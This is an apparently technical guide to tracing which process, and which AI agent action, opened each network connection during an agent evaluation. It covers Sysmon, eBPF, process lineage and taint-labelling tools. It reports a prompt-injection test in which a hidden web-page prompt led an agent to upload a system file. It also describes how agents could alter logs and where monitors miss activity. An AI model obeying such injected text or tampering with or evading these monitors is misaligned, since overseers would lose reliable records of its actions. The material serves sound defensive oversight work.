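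Replay is useful for measuring how much an agent's behavior varies when the pages stay the same, or for giving a script with a fixed route the same content each time, but not for listing the hosts that an agent's work triggers connections to.

### Serving a local copy

The evaluator can also put a working copy of the site on a server in the test network. Kim and colleagues' coding benchmark runs its web applications locally. If the copy has no outside fonts, advertisements or measurement scripts, opening a page triggers no connections to other companies. An unexpected outside connection must then come from the agent's tools, the harness, the browser's own services or the rest of the machine.

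A local copy can answer more requests than a recording. If the copy includes the ferry company's fare search and the data behind it, the agent can enter a date that nobody tried before. Somebody has to build and maintain that search, though, and many sites don't allow others to copy them. The agent may also behave differently if it notices that the site is a copy.

The larger drawback of a local copy is that the evaluator no longer measures the live web. The ferry task asks for research across several sites, and nobody can copy every site an agent might choose. A local copy suits a narrower test, such as whether the agent contacts a forbidden host while it fills in a form, but it can't show what the same form would trigger on the company's real page.

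### An advertising host that appears only in task runs

Suppose the evaluator makes seven runs of the ferry task and seven control runs with Chromium open on a blank page. The host px41.adfirm.example appears in four of the task runs and none of the control runs. Fisher's test gives P = 0.035, which is below the 0.05 threshold for a single test but above the stricter threshold of 0.00083 for 60 destinations.

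The host px41 is missing from three task runs in which the agent also opened the ferry company's page, so its appearance may depend on an advertising auction. To check, the evaluator uses a script to open the pages the agent visited, and runs it seven times. On average, each script run contains three advertising hosts that appear in none of the other six. A task run also contains about three advertising hosts that are missing from the six script runs it is compared with. A new advertising host is therefore normal for these pages, and px41 itself appears in one of the script runs.

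Grouping by registered domain changes the result. The other task runs contain px17 and px52 from the same company, so adfirm.example appears in all seven. The table gives the one-sided P value for each comparison.

| Destination | Task runs | Comparison runs | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| px41.adfirm.example | 4 of 7 | Open browser, 0 of 7 | 0.035 |
| px41.adfirm.example | 4 of 7 | Script, 1 of 7 | 0.13 |
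| adfirm.example | 7 of 7 | Open browser, 0 of 7 | 0.00029 |
| adfirm.example | 7 of 7 | Script, 6 of 7 | 0.50 |
| The cloud provider that hosts it | 7 of 7 | Open browser, 7 of 7 | 1 |

The third row is strong evidence that the task leads to contact with the advertising company, a link hidden when connections were compared by exact host name. The fourth row shows that opening the same pages is enough to produce that contact nearly every time. These connections are best classed as triggered, with no sign that the agent chose the company. The test can't rule out an occasional direct connection as well.

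The last row would have led to the wrong conclusion. The advertising company rents servers from the same cloud provider as the file-synchronisation service, which connects in every run. Grouping by operator treats the two as one destination, so connections to the advertising company look like background traffic.

If adfirm.example had appeared in none of the script runs, P would again be 0.00029, but the agent still might not have chosen to contact the company. For example, the agent may have accepted cookies while the script ignored the cookie notice. The evaluator can make the script accept them too. If the domain still appears only in the task runs, the next step is to find out which process opened those connections.

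## Recording which process opened each connection

If adfirm.example appears in every task run and in no script run, the evaluator needs to know whether Chromium or one of the agent's commands opened the connections. The operating system keeps that information only while a connection exists, so a recorder has to save it during the run. Such records, called process telemetry, show which processes started, which connections they opened and which domain names they looked up.

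### From a program's request to a packet

Suppose the agent uses curl on a Linux machine to fetch the ferry company's price list. First, curl gets the server's address from the system's resolver. It then requests a socket, the kernel's record of one end of a connection. Next it calls connect, a system call (a request from a program to the kernel), with the server's address and port. The kernel picks an unused source port, such as 51544, stores it in the socket and sends the first packet.

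The best time to read the process identifier is during the connect call, because the kernel is then handling curl's request. The call contains the server's address, but the kernel usually hasn't picked the source port yet, so the recorder has to read the port from the socket a moment later.

Once a packet is on its way, the process responsible for it is harder to identify. In *Process level network security monitoring & enforcement with eBPF*, Fournier, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes several attempts to identify it using eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small verified programs in the kernel. Fournier wanted to check every packet entering or leaving a container against rules for the process responsible.

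The eBPF programs that filter packets on an interface can't read the current process identifier. Some packets, such as the kernel's replies to pings, don't come from a process. Programs attached elsewhere in the network code can read the identifier, but it sometimes belongs to the wrong process. When one container sent data to another on the same host, Fournier's recorder attributed both the data and the other container's acknowledgement to the sending process. The kernel had probably handled the acknowledgement before it switched to another process.

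Fournier also tried socket cookies, unique numbers that the kernel gives to sockets. The cookie was nearly always zero on the host's side of a container's interface, because the kernel often hasn't matched the packet to a socket at that point.

The method that worked was to register each connection when a process opens it. An eBPF program attached to one of the kernel's security checks stores the process identifier with the network namespace, local address and port. When a packet passes, another program uses the namespace, address and port to look up the process. This fails when two processes send pings at once, because pings have no ports. The checks added about 200 microseconds to an ordinary packet and at worst about 400 to a DNS packet, which is too little to matter for loading a web page.

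### Polling and recording events

The simplest recorder polls, meaning it reads the operating system's table of open connections at regular intervals. The Windows detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* does this once an hour. The table gives each connection's remote address and the process that owns it, but no host name. A connection that opens and closes between two readings leaves no usable record, because its entry may remain in the table briefly after it closes, but without an owner.

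The chance of catching a connection follows the same rule as the chance that a run includes a timed update. For a connection lasting L milliseconds and a reading every I milliseconds, it is

min(1, L/I).

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, tested how closely a real recorder matches this ideal. Their system, ExecWeave, combines an agent's own records with operating-system records. Its portable version polls for processes and connections as often as every 20 milliseconds. In each trial, a test program waited for a random time, started a short-lived child process and opened a TCP connection to a server on the same machine. The program kept its own record of both, so the researchers could check what the recorder had caught. They ran 30 trials on Ubuntu Linux for each combination of eight child lifetimes and six polling intervals.

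The table gives six of those combinations. The ideal rates are calculated from the formula and the median lifetime that the parent process measured.

| Child's lifetime | Polling interval | Ideal rate | Children detected | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 of 30 | 0–11% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39–73% |
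| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 of 30 (70%) | 52–83% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 27–61% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 of 30 (100%) | 89–100% |

Most of these results are compatible with the formula. Even the zero is unsurprising, because at a 3% detection rate the child would go undetected in all 30 trials about 37% of the time. Only the first row is clearly too low, with 18 detections when the formula predicts between 24 and 25.

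Two small timing errors could explain the shortfall. The parent measured the child's lifetime from launch until it had finished waiting for the child, so the child was probably visible for less than 16 milliseconds. The recorder also needs time for each reading, and the operating system may run it late, so the real interval can exceed 20 milliseconds. If the child was visible for the full 16 milliseconds, a 60% detection rate corresponds to an interval of about 27 milliseconds. The extra 7 milliseconds lengthens a 20-millisecond interval by about a third but would barely affect a 500-millisecond one.

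The recorder caught the test connections about as often as the child processes, for example 19 times in the first row and 13 times in the fifth. At a 500-millisecond interval, a curl download lasting 200 milliseconds would have about a 40% chance of being caught. If the agent ran such a command five times, the recorder would catch at least one run 92% of the time. Polling can be good enough to tell whether an agent uses a tool, but it is a poor way to list all of the agent's connections.

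Slow polling can also miss longer connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* includes a test agent that called a server every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. About one scan in three detected the agent, although the connection was open at least half the time. The detector may also have needed to catch one of the agent's short-lived shell processes.

Frequent polling can slow the machine down. Wong and Chen timed three workloads with and without their recorder, and the median increases in running time were 409%, 85% and 62%. The shortest workload went from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds and the longest from 4.1 to 6.7. Starting and stopping the recorder accounts for much of the first increase, but the recorder also slowed the workloads while it ran, since the added time grew from about 0.4 seconds on the shortest to 2.6 on the longest. These workloads consisted of file operations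 and child processes, and the recorder was also watching the file system. An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model, so its relative slowdown would probably be smaller.

An event recorder makes a record whenever a process starts or opens a connection, so it doesn't depend on checking at the right moment. It can also have lower overhead than polling. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overhead below 8% for an eBPF recorder built for AI agents. The two studies used different workloads, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but nothing in them favors polling on a machine that supports event recording.

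### Windows records

Sysmon and the Windows Filtering Platform, the part of Windows that firewalls use to allow or block connections, both record events that can show which process opened a connection. The main ones contain the following fields.

| Record | Process | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sysmon event 1, process creation | Process number, unique identifier, program path, command line and user, plus the parent's details | Start time and a hash of the program file |
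| Sysmon event 3, network connection | Process number, unique identifier, program path and user | Time, protocol, both addresses and ports, host names and whether this machine opened the connection |
| Sysmon event 22, DNS query | Process number, unique identifier and program path | Time, name looked up, result code and addresses returned |
| Filtering-platform event 5156, permitted connection | Process number and program path | Time, protocol, direction, both addresses and ports, and the filter that allowed it |

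Sysmon's Event 3 is off by default. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024), the tool's documentation, gives a sample configuration that turns it on for ports 80 and 443 but excludes Internet Explorer. A configuration like that suits a company watching for malware, but it would miss an agent's connections to other ports. For an agent run, it makes more sense to record every connection and filter the log afterwards.

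The host names in event 3 can be misleading. Sysmon gets them through reverse DNS lookups, which often return a name chosen by the hosting company. In one user's log, a curl request to learn.microsoft.com has an Akamai server name as its destination. Event 22 is a better source because it records the name that the process looked up, even if the lookup failed or Windows answered it from its cache. It doesn't cover lookups that bypass the Windows resolver, which some browsers can make. Sysmon's reverse lookups may add DNS traffic to the capture, but a setting turns them off.

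Short-lived processes cause gaps in Sysmon's records too. In a Microsoft support forum post, *Process information missing from network connection events*, Michael_N (2021) reported that the connection event (event 3) for a wget download had a process number but no program name and an all-zero unique identifier. Another user, fkl, saw the same with curl in 2022. fkl then wrote a test program that connected to a server, waited and exited. Without the wait, Sysmon recorded no program, user or unique identifier. With a 1.5-second wait it often recorded the user and identifier, and with a wait of about 2.5 seconds or more it recorded everything. Process Monitor, another Microsoft tool, identified the program every time.

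These are informal tests of old versions, and fkl couldn't reproduce the fault on a Windows 10 virtual machine. But agents run many commands that finish in under a second, so the tests are still worth repeating on the evaluator's own machine. A filter that selects events by program name would also discard these connections. fkl worked around this by adding a rule that keeps any event with an all-zero identifier.

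The timestamp can also be wrong. *UtcTime and other fields are wrong in DnsQuery events from short-lived processes* (McCormack, 2021) describes a single ping to an Irish website. Sysmon's timestamp for the DNS lookup was about 12 seconds before the ping process started, and the program name was missing. The process number and a second timestamp in the event's header were correct, so an evaluator can use them to find the matching process-creation event (event 1).

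Filtering-platform records provide an independent check on Sysmon. Microsoft's *5156(S): The Windows Filtering Platform has permitted a connection* suggests matching the event's process number to the one in event 4688, which Windows writes when a process starts. Event 5156 has no command line, parent process or unique identifier. It also records permission to connect, so it may appear for a connection the server never answered.

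An administrator can turn on these records with a command listed in Elastic's *Audit Filtering Platform Connection*. Microsoft's *Audit Filtering Platform Connection* recommends recording successful connections on high-value computers where someone needs to monitor traffic to or from untrusted addresses. A busy desktop produces many of these events, but the volume should be manageable for a twenty-minute run.

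### Linux and macOS records

The Linux audit system writes a record whenever a system call matches a rule. Most installations have no rule for connect, so the evaluator has to add one. The resulting event has several parts that share a serial number. One part contains the process ID, the parent process ID, the user, the program path and the result of the call, and another contains the destination address and port. The source port is missing, which makes the event harder to match to a packet.

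A rule for `connect` calls also misses some UDP traffic, because a program can send a UDP message without connecting first. Recording the send calls would capture this traffic, but a long transfer could produce thousands of events.

strace is a command-line tool that starts a program, or attaches to a running one, and logs its system calls. It can follow every child process that the program starts, so running the harness under strace records the connect calls of all the agent's commands. ExecWeave has an alternative recorder for Linux that uses strace and separates successful connections from failed or unfinished ones. This distinction is useful because many programs ask the kernel not to make them wait, in which case connect returns before the connection is ready.

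strace misses everything outside the tree of processes it follows, such as a sync client that was already running. It also pauses a process at each call it records. That can slow a program with many system calls considerably and change the timing that the evaluator wants to measure.

An eBPF recorder can cover the whole machine without pausing processes in this way. When a connection opens, it can save the process ID, program name, network namespace, both addresses and both ports. No standard set of fields exists, so the evaluator has to check what a particular tool records. Loading eBPF programs normally requires administrator rights.

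Where an eBPF program is attached also affects what it records. Fournier points out that probes on network system calls can easily identify the calling process, but they cover only TCP and UDP, and they capture the data a program passed to the kernel rather than the packets. Linux programs can also submit network operations through the io_uring interface without making the usual system calls. Probes on connect and send would miss those operations, but a probe deeper in the network code could catch them.

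On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports when processes start and exit, but not ordinary internet connections. A network extension, built with a second Apple framework, can inspect each new connection and get its addresses, ports and the program it belongs to. Neither framework records anything until someone installs an application that uses it, which needs Apple's authorisation and the user's or administrator's approval.

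Recent macOS versions can give a network extension the identities of both the application a connection serves and the process that created the connection. These differ when a system process connects on an application's behalf. This could help with cases like the extra Safari connection that Leith traced to com.apple.geod, if macOS supplies the application's identity. ExecWeave's polling recorder also runs on macOS and Windows, but Wong and Chen measured its detection rates only on Linux.

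### Matching process records to packets

To match the process log to the packet capture, the evaluator corrects for any difference between their clocks, then takes a connection's protocol, addresses and ports from the capture and looks for the same values in the log. The time in the log should be within a second or two of the connection's first packet. If exactly one process matches, the evaluator attributes the connection to it. If none or several match, the evaluator leaves the connection unattributed.

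In the example, the capture shows 10.0.2.15 port 51544 connecting to 203.0.113.20 port 443 at 6 minutes 12 seconds. Sysmon's event 3 should have the same addresses and ports at nearly the same time, along with curl's process number and unique identifier. The same identifier appears in event 1, which records curl's full command line and its parent process.

The time of each connection matters even when all its addresses and ports are recorded, because computers reuse source ports. Windows normally has about 16,000 source ports for outgoing connections, and Linux has about 28,000. Reuse is unlikely to make two connections look the same in a twenty-minute recording, but it can on a machine recorded all day.

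If the log has no source port, as with Linux audit events, the match relies on the destination and the time. Suppose other processes connect to the same address and port r times per minute, at random moments, and the evaluator accepts any record within a window of w minutes. The chance of at least one false candidate is

1 − e^(−rw).

At 1.5 connections per minute and a total window of four seconds, the risk is about 10%. It is higher while a page is loading because browsers open connections in bursts.

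*zeek-osquery* (2020) matched network connections to processes by combining Zeek, which monitors network traffic, with osquery, which collects information about processes on each machine. It identified the process and user for 96.05% of TCP connections and 86.61% of all flows. Some short-lived flows ended before the process data arrived. DNS flows were often ambiguous, and leaving them out raised the share matched to a single process from 88.53% to 93.15%.

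These figures include any flows the system matched incorrectly. The evaluation is also more than six years old and didn't involve AI agents. The match rate might be lower for an agent that runs many brief commands, because *zeek-osquery* had trouble when a process started another program that immediately opened a connection.

Process numbers need the same care as ports, because Windows can reuse a number after a process exits. Suppose curl runs as process 4820 for three seconds in minute 6, and Windows gives that number to a software updater in minute 9. An evaluator who matches by number alone could attribute the updater's connections to curl, and therefore to the agent.

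Sysmon distinguishes processes that reuse the same number by giving each one a unique identifier, which stays the same across that process's events. On Linux, the process number, the process's start time and an identifier for the current boot can be combined for the same purpose. If the log has only process numbers, the evaluator can use start and exit records to find which process held the number when the connection opened. Sysmon records exits as event 5, but the sample configuration in its documentation turns that event off. A parent process that appears to have started after its child is a sign of a reused number.

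On Linux, a process running in a container can have process ID 17 inside the container and 24310 on the host, so the evaluator has to know where the recorder ran. Containers on separate private networks can also have the same address, so Fournier stored the network namespace with each connection.

If the capture point is beyond the host's address translation, the addresses and ports in the packets may not match the process log. The evaluator then needs the translation records or a second capture on the container's side. Fournier solved this by attaching eBPF programs to several interfaces and comparing the addresses before and after translation.

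### When the recorded process acted for another

A perfect match identifies the process that opened the connection, but that process may have done so for another program. DNS is the most common case. When curl looks up the ferry company on Windows, a shared service sends the query, so the packets belong to that service no matter which program requested the lookup. Event 22 solves this on Windows because it records the requesting process. Linux systems with a shared resolver need similar records from the programs or the resolver, since the packets won't identify the requesting program.

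Download services work similarly. The Windows Background Intelligent Transfer Service (BITS) downloads files for other programs. If the agent uses PowerShell to request a file through BITS, the connection comes from svchost.exe, a program that hosts many Windows services. The download may continue after PowerShell has closed. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One Windows event list* gives svchost.exe as the acting process even for the event that records a new BITS job. The evaluator might find the request in PowerShell's command line, which event 1 records, but not if a script made the request without starting a new process.

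Security products, VPN clients and debugging tools sometimes run a proxy on the same machine. Process records then show that curl connected to the proxy and that the proxy connected to the ferry company. If several programs use the proxy at the same time, only the proxy's log can reliably match each program's connection with the corresponding outgoing one.

Process records can't separate requests that Chromium merges into one connection, because event 3 records only the opening of the connection. Chromium sends most of its traffic from one shared network process, so the process ID doesn't separate tabs, extensions and browser services.

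Some agent harnesses have the same problem because they fetch web pages themselves instead of starting a command such as curl. Such a harness's page downloads, model calls and usage reports all come from one process, so the process record can't distinguish them, although many can be told apart by destination.

Processes can share a socket. On Linux, a child process can inherit an open socket from its parent, and a process can send a socket to an unrelated process through a local channel. The connect record then identifies the process that opened the connection, even if another process sent the data. Recording send calls shows which process sent the data, but it produces many more events.

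The way Linux starts programs can also put the wrong name in a record. A shell starts curl by copying itself and then replacing the copy's program with curl, which keeps the copy's process ID. A recorder that saved the program's name before the replacement will attribute curl's connection to the shell. Recording program replacements as well as new processes fixes this.

For a virtual machine, the process recorder has to run inside the guest. For a container, the host can record the processes, but it needs the container's namespace or control group (the kernel's label for a set of processes) to identify which container each process belongs to.

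### Lost and altered records

A missing record is weak evidence that nothing happened. Recorders store events in a buffer before writing them to disk, and may discard some if events arrive faster than they can write them. Sysmon writes event 255 when it has an internal error, which can happen under heavy load. The Linux audit system counts the records it loses, and many eBPF tools keep a similar count. The evaluator should save these counts with each run.

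Evaluators can also check the process log against the packet capture. If the capture contains 200 connections and 30 have no match in the log, either the log missed at least 15% of them or the matching failed. A connection that appears only in the log may be a loopback connection, a failed attempt or traffic through an unrecorded interface. An evaluator who attributes an unmatched connection to the only remaining candidate can easily pick the wrong process, because the log may have missed the right one.

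The agent could also alter the records, deliberately or while tidying up files. If its account can write to the log, or stop or reconfigure the recorder, the log is only as reliable as the agent. The safest arrangement is to run the agent as an ordinary user, run the recorder under a separate privileged account, and copy events to another machine as they occur. Checksums kept on the same machine offer limited protection. Wong and Chen warn that ExecWeave's checksum file doesn't protect against someone who can change both it and the records.

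Sysmon runs as a protected process, which blocks many kinds of interference, but an administrator can still uninstall or reconfigure it. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists event 4 for the service starting or stopping and event 16 for a configuration change. Either event during a run is a reason to check the rest of that run's log.

A record can also be false. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that any program running as the user can write events to the Windows log under the detector's name, and advises accepting scan results only if they carry the system account's identity. Fournier acknowledges a similar weakness in his recorder. It stores the program path as given at launch, without resolving it to a full path, so one program could pass as another. A hash of the program file, which Sysmon records in event 1, is harder to fake, but it doesn't show what a general-purpose program such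 as Python or PowerShell was running.

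## Linking a process to the agent's actions

A process log might show that curl connected to 203.0.113.20 in minute 6, but not whether the agent asked for the download. The machine's owner may have a script that runs curl every hour, or the harness may use curl to check for its own updates.

The harness's session log has the opposite gap, because it records that the model asked for a command but doesn't prove that the command ran or show what it connected to. To attribute the connection, the evaluator has to join the two records. The strongest evidence is an identifier passed along with the request, followed by the process's descent from the harness, a match between its arguments and the model's tool call, and closeness in time.

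### Identifiers that travel with the request

Harnesses usually give each tool call an ID. The harness can put that ID in an environment variable, a named value that a process passes to the processes it starts. If the recorder saves the variable when curl starts, curl's record contains the ID of the tool call that started it. The evaluator can then match each curl command to its tool call, even when two commands start in the same instant.

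*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that itself records an explicit chain from the model call through the tool to the resource the tool used. The runtime also lists any evidence missing from the chain. It isn't meant to cover the rest of the machine or to explain why the model chose the tool.

A shared identifier proves less when neither record identifies a process. If the harness and a model gateway both log request 81, the two entries concern the same request, but they don't show which process on the machine opened a connection. Wong and Chen therefore have ExecWeave mark such links as exact but not causal. They also warn against treating a tool-call ID as a process ID.

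Few products carry an identifier the whole way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, calls the lack of a common format for agent records a central open problem. Ordinary programs also lose the identifier. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace identifier doesn't pass automatically through a file to a program that reads the file later.

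### Process lineage

When the agent asks for a download, the harness starts a shell and the shell starts curl. A recorder that logs every process start can trace curl back through the shell to the harness. This tree of parent and child processes is called the process lineage. A curl command that the owner scheduled to run hourly descends from the system's scheduler instead, so lineage distinguishes the two even if they fetch the same file.

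The recorder has to build the tree as the processes start. If the shell exits before curl does, Linux gives curl a new parent, often the system's first process. After that, the process table no longer shows a link between curl and the harness.

Lineage can also include too much. A harness may start a package manager to check for harness updates, and that process descends from the harness just as curl does. It helps to attribute only the processes under the harness's command tool to the agent, and to class the rest as harness processes until other evidence links them to a tool call.

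Lineage also can't separate agents that share a process. Wong and Chen ran a group chat between agents built with AutoGen, a multi-agent framework. All three resulting agent-to-process links led to the same framework process. If that process had contacted an unexpected host, lineage couldn't have shown which agent was responsible.

When an agent's harness keeps one shell open for many commands, process lineage shows that curl came from that shell but not which tool call ran it. The evaluator needs curl's arguments or the time it ran to find the tool call.

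### Arguments, addresses and time

Suppose the model's tool call contains the full address of a ferry company's price list, and a curl process starts a fifth of a second later with the same address in its arguments. An unrelated process is unlikely to use the same long address at that moment, so the match is strong evidence that the tool call started the process. A match on the word "python" alone is weak evidence, because another Python program could easily start in the same minute.

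A command's arguments often don't include the destination. If the agent writes a script called fetch_fares.py and runs it, the command includes the script's name but no host. The evaluator then has to read the script, which may not be enough if the script gets its addresses from a downloaded page. curl may also follow a redirect to a host that isn't in the command.

AcTrail, another tool for recording agents on Linux, rightly requires more evidence than a matching command. One of its examples detects when an agent starts a second agent. It treats a command line that looks like a launch of Claude Code only as a hint, and also requires a captured model request from the new process.

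Timing is the weakest evidence because unrelated activity on the machine can happen at the same moment as a tool call. If a process is already known to descend from the harness, though, timing can help identify which tool call led to it.

### How AgentSight joins the records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines lineage, arguments and time, using eBPF to collect the evidence from outside the agent. It first reads the conversation with the model. A harness passes the readable text of each message to an encryption library before sending it, so AgentSight places one probe on the library's write function to copy the text before encryption and another on the read function to copy the reply after decryption. This needs no proxy or substitute certificate, and it gives the evaluator the model's tool calls even if the harness's own log is incomplete.

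Another eBPF program records process starts and selected system calls, including connect, and builds the process tree. A filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent's process and its descendants. This keeps the volume of events manageable, but AgentSight as a result discards connections made by the sync client before matching begins.

The tool then looks for actions that follow a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of later system calls. Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment of it.

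A window this short works only if the harness acts at once. If the harness waits ten seconds for a person to approve a command, the command starts well outside the window. A long installation may also open connections minutes after the response that started it. The process's lineage and arguments can still link these connections to the agent.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to build a C project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, covering the sequence from the page fetch to the upload, and the second model identified an attack. The upload was a direct connection, even though the instruction to make it came from the web page.

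The test made linking fairly easy, since everything happened in one session and under one process tree. Zheng and colleagues write that their signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but this seems too strong because they give no error rate for the links.

They measured how much the tool slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the tool and three times without it. The running time rose by 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. Three runs is very few, because the time also depends on how quickly a remote model responds.

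AgentSight has changed since the paper. According to eunomia-bpf's project page for release 1.0.29, several commands now work on Windows, macOS and Linux without eBPF by reading the session files that agents save. When the live view lacks the necessary privileges, it falls back to those files and to snapshots of running processes. This makes the tool easier to use, but the agent product writes the session files, so they aren't an independent check on the agent. An evaluator should note which source produced each record.

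Recording with eBPF still works only on Linux. Some programs, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. The current release looks for the copy inside the program. The release can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, partly because Cursor's messages aren't in the text format that the tool parses, so it uses Cursor's session files. The project still puts the overhead at less than 3%.

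### Chance matches in a time window

The evaluator can calculate how many background connections will fall within a window by accident. If background connections occur at random at a rate of b per second, and the evaluator searches w seconds after each of R model responses, the expected number of accidental matches is

b × w × R.

With 0.1 background connections a second and a 0.5-second window for each of 40 responses, an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 background connections fall within the windows by chance. In a twenty-minute run, that is 2 of the 120 background connections. The chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

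If the agent opened 18 connections within the windows, the two accidental matches would make up a tenth of all matches. A window of 0.1 seconds reduces the expected number of accidental matches to 0.4, but it may miss real connections from commands that take longer to start.

The calculation applies to an evaluator who matches every connection on the machine by time alone. AgentSight searches only the agent's process tree, which excludes the sync client and most other background services. The harness's own connections remain, and their timing isn't random, because the harness may send a usage report after every model response. These reports could fall in all 40 windows, far more often than the formula predicts.

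Background connections from other programs can come in bursts too. A simple check is to lay the 40 response times over the recording of a control run and count the matches. Any matches must be coincidental, because the agent wasn't working on the task in that run. Repeating this with several control runs gives a typical number of coincidental matches for that machine, though this number doesn't account for traffic that only appears when the machine is busy.

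### Where lineage fails

Lineage covers only the processes that the agent starts, so it fails when the agent gives work to a service that is already running. If the agent asks Docker to download a container image, the docker command passes the request to a service that has probably been running since the machine started. That service, whose ancestors don't include the harness, opens the connection. A browser that was open before the agent started using it causes the same problem.

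The evaluator can sometimes use weaker evidence to link a process to the agent's actions. The docker command descends from the harness, and its arguments include the image name. If the service's log shows a request for the same image a moment later, the two records together are good evidence that the command led to the request. The sync client's upload of the ferry notes is harder to link to the agent, because the agent never sends the client a request.

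Scheduled jobs can also delay a connection until long after the agent's actions. Suppose the agent sets up a daily check of ferry fares and then finishes. The next morning, the system's scheduler starts the job, which contacts the ferry company. By then the harness has exited, the job descends from the scheduler, and no model response occurred within hours of the connection. By the counterfactual test, the agent's task caused the connection, but an evaluator who looked only at that morning's records would class it as background traffic.

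Files can carry the agent's influence from one session to another. An agent may save a script that a person runs a week later, or add a line to the file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. In the second case, the later connection has a complete lineage, but it leads to the later session. The earlier session that added the instruction doesn't appear in the process tree.

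### Labels on processes, files and sockets

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to keep these links by attaching labels to whatever the agent touches. Like AgentSight, it reads messages to and from the model at the encryption library. When a process sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe creates a number for that chain of events and labels the sending thread with it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

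- A new process takes its parent's label.
- A labelled process that writes to a file passes the label to the file.
- A process that opens or runs a labelled file takes the file's label.
- A labelled process that connects or sends data passes the label to the socket, and a process that receives the data takes it from there.

AgentLoupe stores the labels in the kernel under the identity of each process, file or socket, so a file keeps its label after the agent exits. A connection recorded the next morning can still carry the original chain's number.

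These rules would cover the ferry notes. When the agent saves the notes, the file gets the label. The sync client takes the label when it opens the file and passes it to the upload. But the client may still have the label in minute 15, when it makes a routine check of its server. That check would look like a consequence of the agent's work, although the client would have made it anyway. A backup program or malware scanner that opens every new file could pick up the label in the same way.

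In the extreme case, labels spread until they cover most of the machine and no longer distinguish anything, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. AgentLoupe limits it by starting a new chain for each independent prompt. If the process has an older label, the tool records a link between the two chains without merging them. It also blocks certain transfers between sessions, and users can exclude particular items or make labels expire.

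Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two cases. In one, an agent created a scheduled job, which the system later ran outside the agent's process tree. The job opened a network connection within the test machine. AgentLoupe made 165 log entries and linked the connection to the conversation with the model that had produced the job's script.

In the other case, one session changed a file of standing instructions, and a later session read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. The tool made 126 entries and connected the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links. That follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave direct comparisons on such cases to future work.

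They did compare how much the two tools slowed Claude Code on three tasks of the same general kinds as those in the AgentSight paper. Each figure is the increase in running time compared with a machine running neither tool.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
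| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight may agree only by chance, since the figures for each task differ. With label spreading turned off, the compiling task ran 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe than with no tool, which gives an idea of how noisy averages of five runs are. Label spreading accounted for essentially all of the time AgentLoupe added to that task.

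Accuracy is a bigger open question than speed. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses true ones. Two successful cases show that the method can work, but a tool that labelled every process on the machine as the agent's would also have linked both connections to it.

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, is narrower than AgentLoupe and was tested more often. It marks processes and files that come from an agent, but it doesn't read the conversation with the model, so it can't identify which response led to an action. Agent-Warden passes a file's mark to a process only after the process has read data from the file, whereas AgentLoupe passes it as soon as the process opens the file.

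In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an independent program read it later. Cui and colleagues ran this 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two kinds of processor. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs. If the runs were independent, the true miss rate for this chain is probably below about 2.5%. However, they tested only one scripted chain and counted only expected links, so the result doesn't show how often Agent-Warden adds false ones. In a separate stress test, the average added running time ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%.

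Agent-Warden's design creates some false links because, when a marked process exits, it associates the parent process with the mark whether or not the parent used anything the process produced. Cui and colleagues note that if the process has changed parents, the parent associated with the mark may be a system process such as systemd, which starts many of a Linux machine's services. If systemd then passed the mark to every service it started, much of the machine's later background traffic would seem to come from the agent.

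Agent-Warden's file marks also disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and clears its record of the file. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory too, so a restart would presumably erase them. For the daily fare check, the evaluator may have to keep a copy of the job's files and look up which session created them. Agent-Warden doesn't yet pass marks through network connections, so it needs a separate connection log to show what a marked process contacted.

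### Linking only when one process fits

ExecWeave, whose polling recorder often missed short-lived processes, matches commands to processes more cautiously. It takes a command from the agent's records and looks for processes that could have carried it out. The search begins at the time of the command and lasts three seconds by default, but ends sooner if the harness records that the tool call succeeded or failed, or if the agent issues another command.

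A process is a candidate if its program name or the start of its command line fits the command, or if its remaining arguments match exactly. ExecWeave creates a link if there is exactly one candidate, and otherwise creates none.

ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the type of match. The score isn't a probability, and the tool never uses it to choose between candidates. ExecWeave abstains on some kinds of shell syntax that it can't reduce to a single program. This could exclude a lot of an agent's work, because agents often combine several commands in one line.

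The tool keeps separate counts of abstentions for when it found several candidates, found none, or couldn't interpret the command, which is useful because the remedies differ. More detailed arguments may distinguish between several candidates, and a better recorder may find a process that polling missed.

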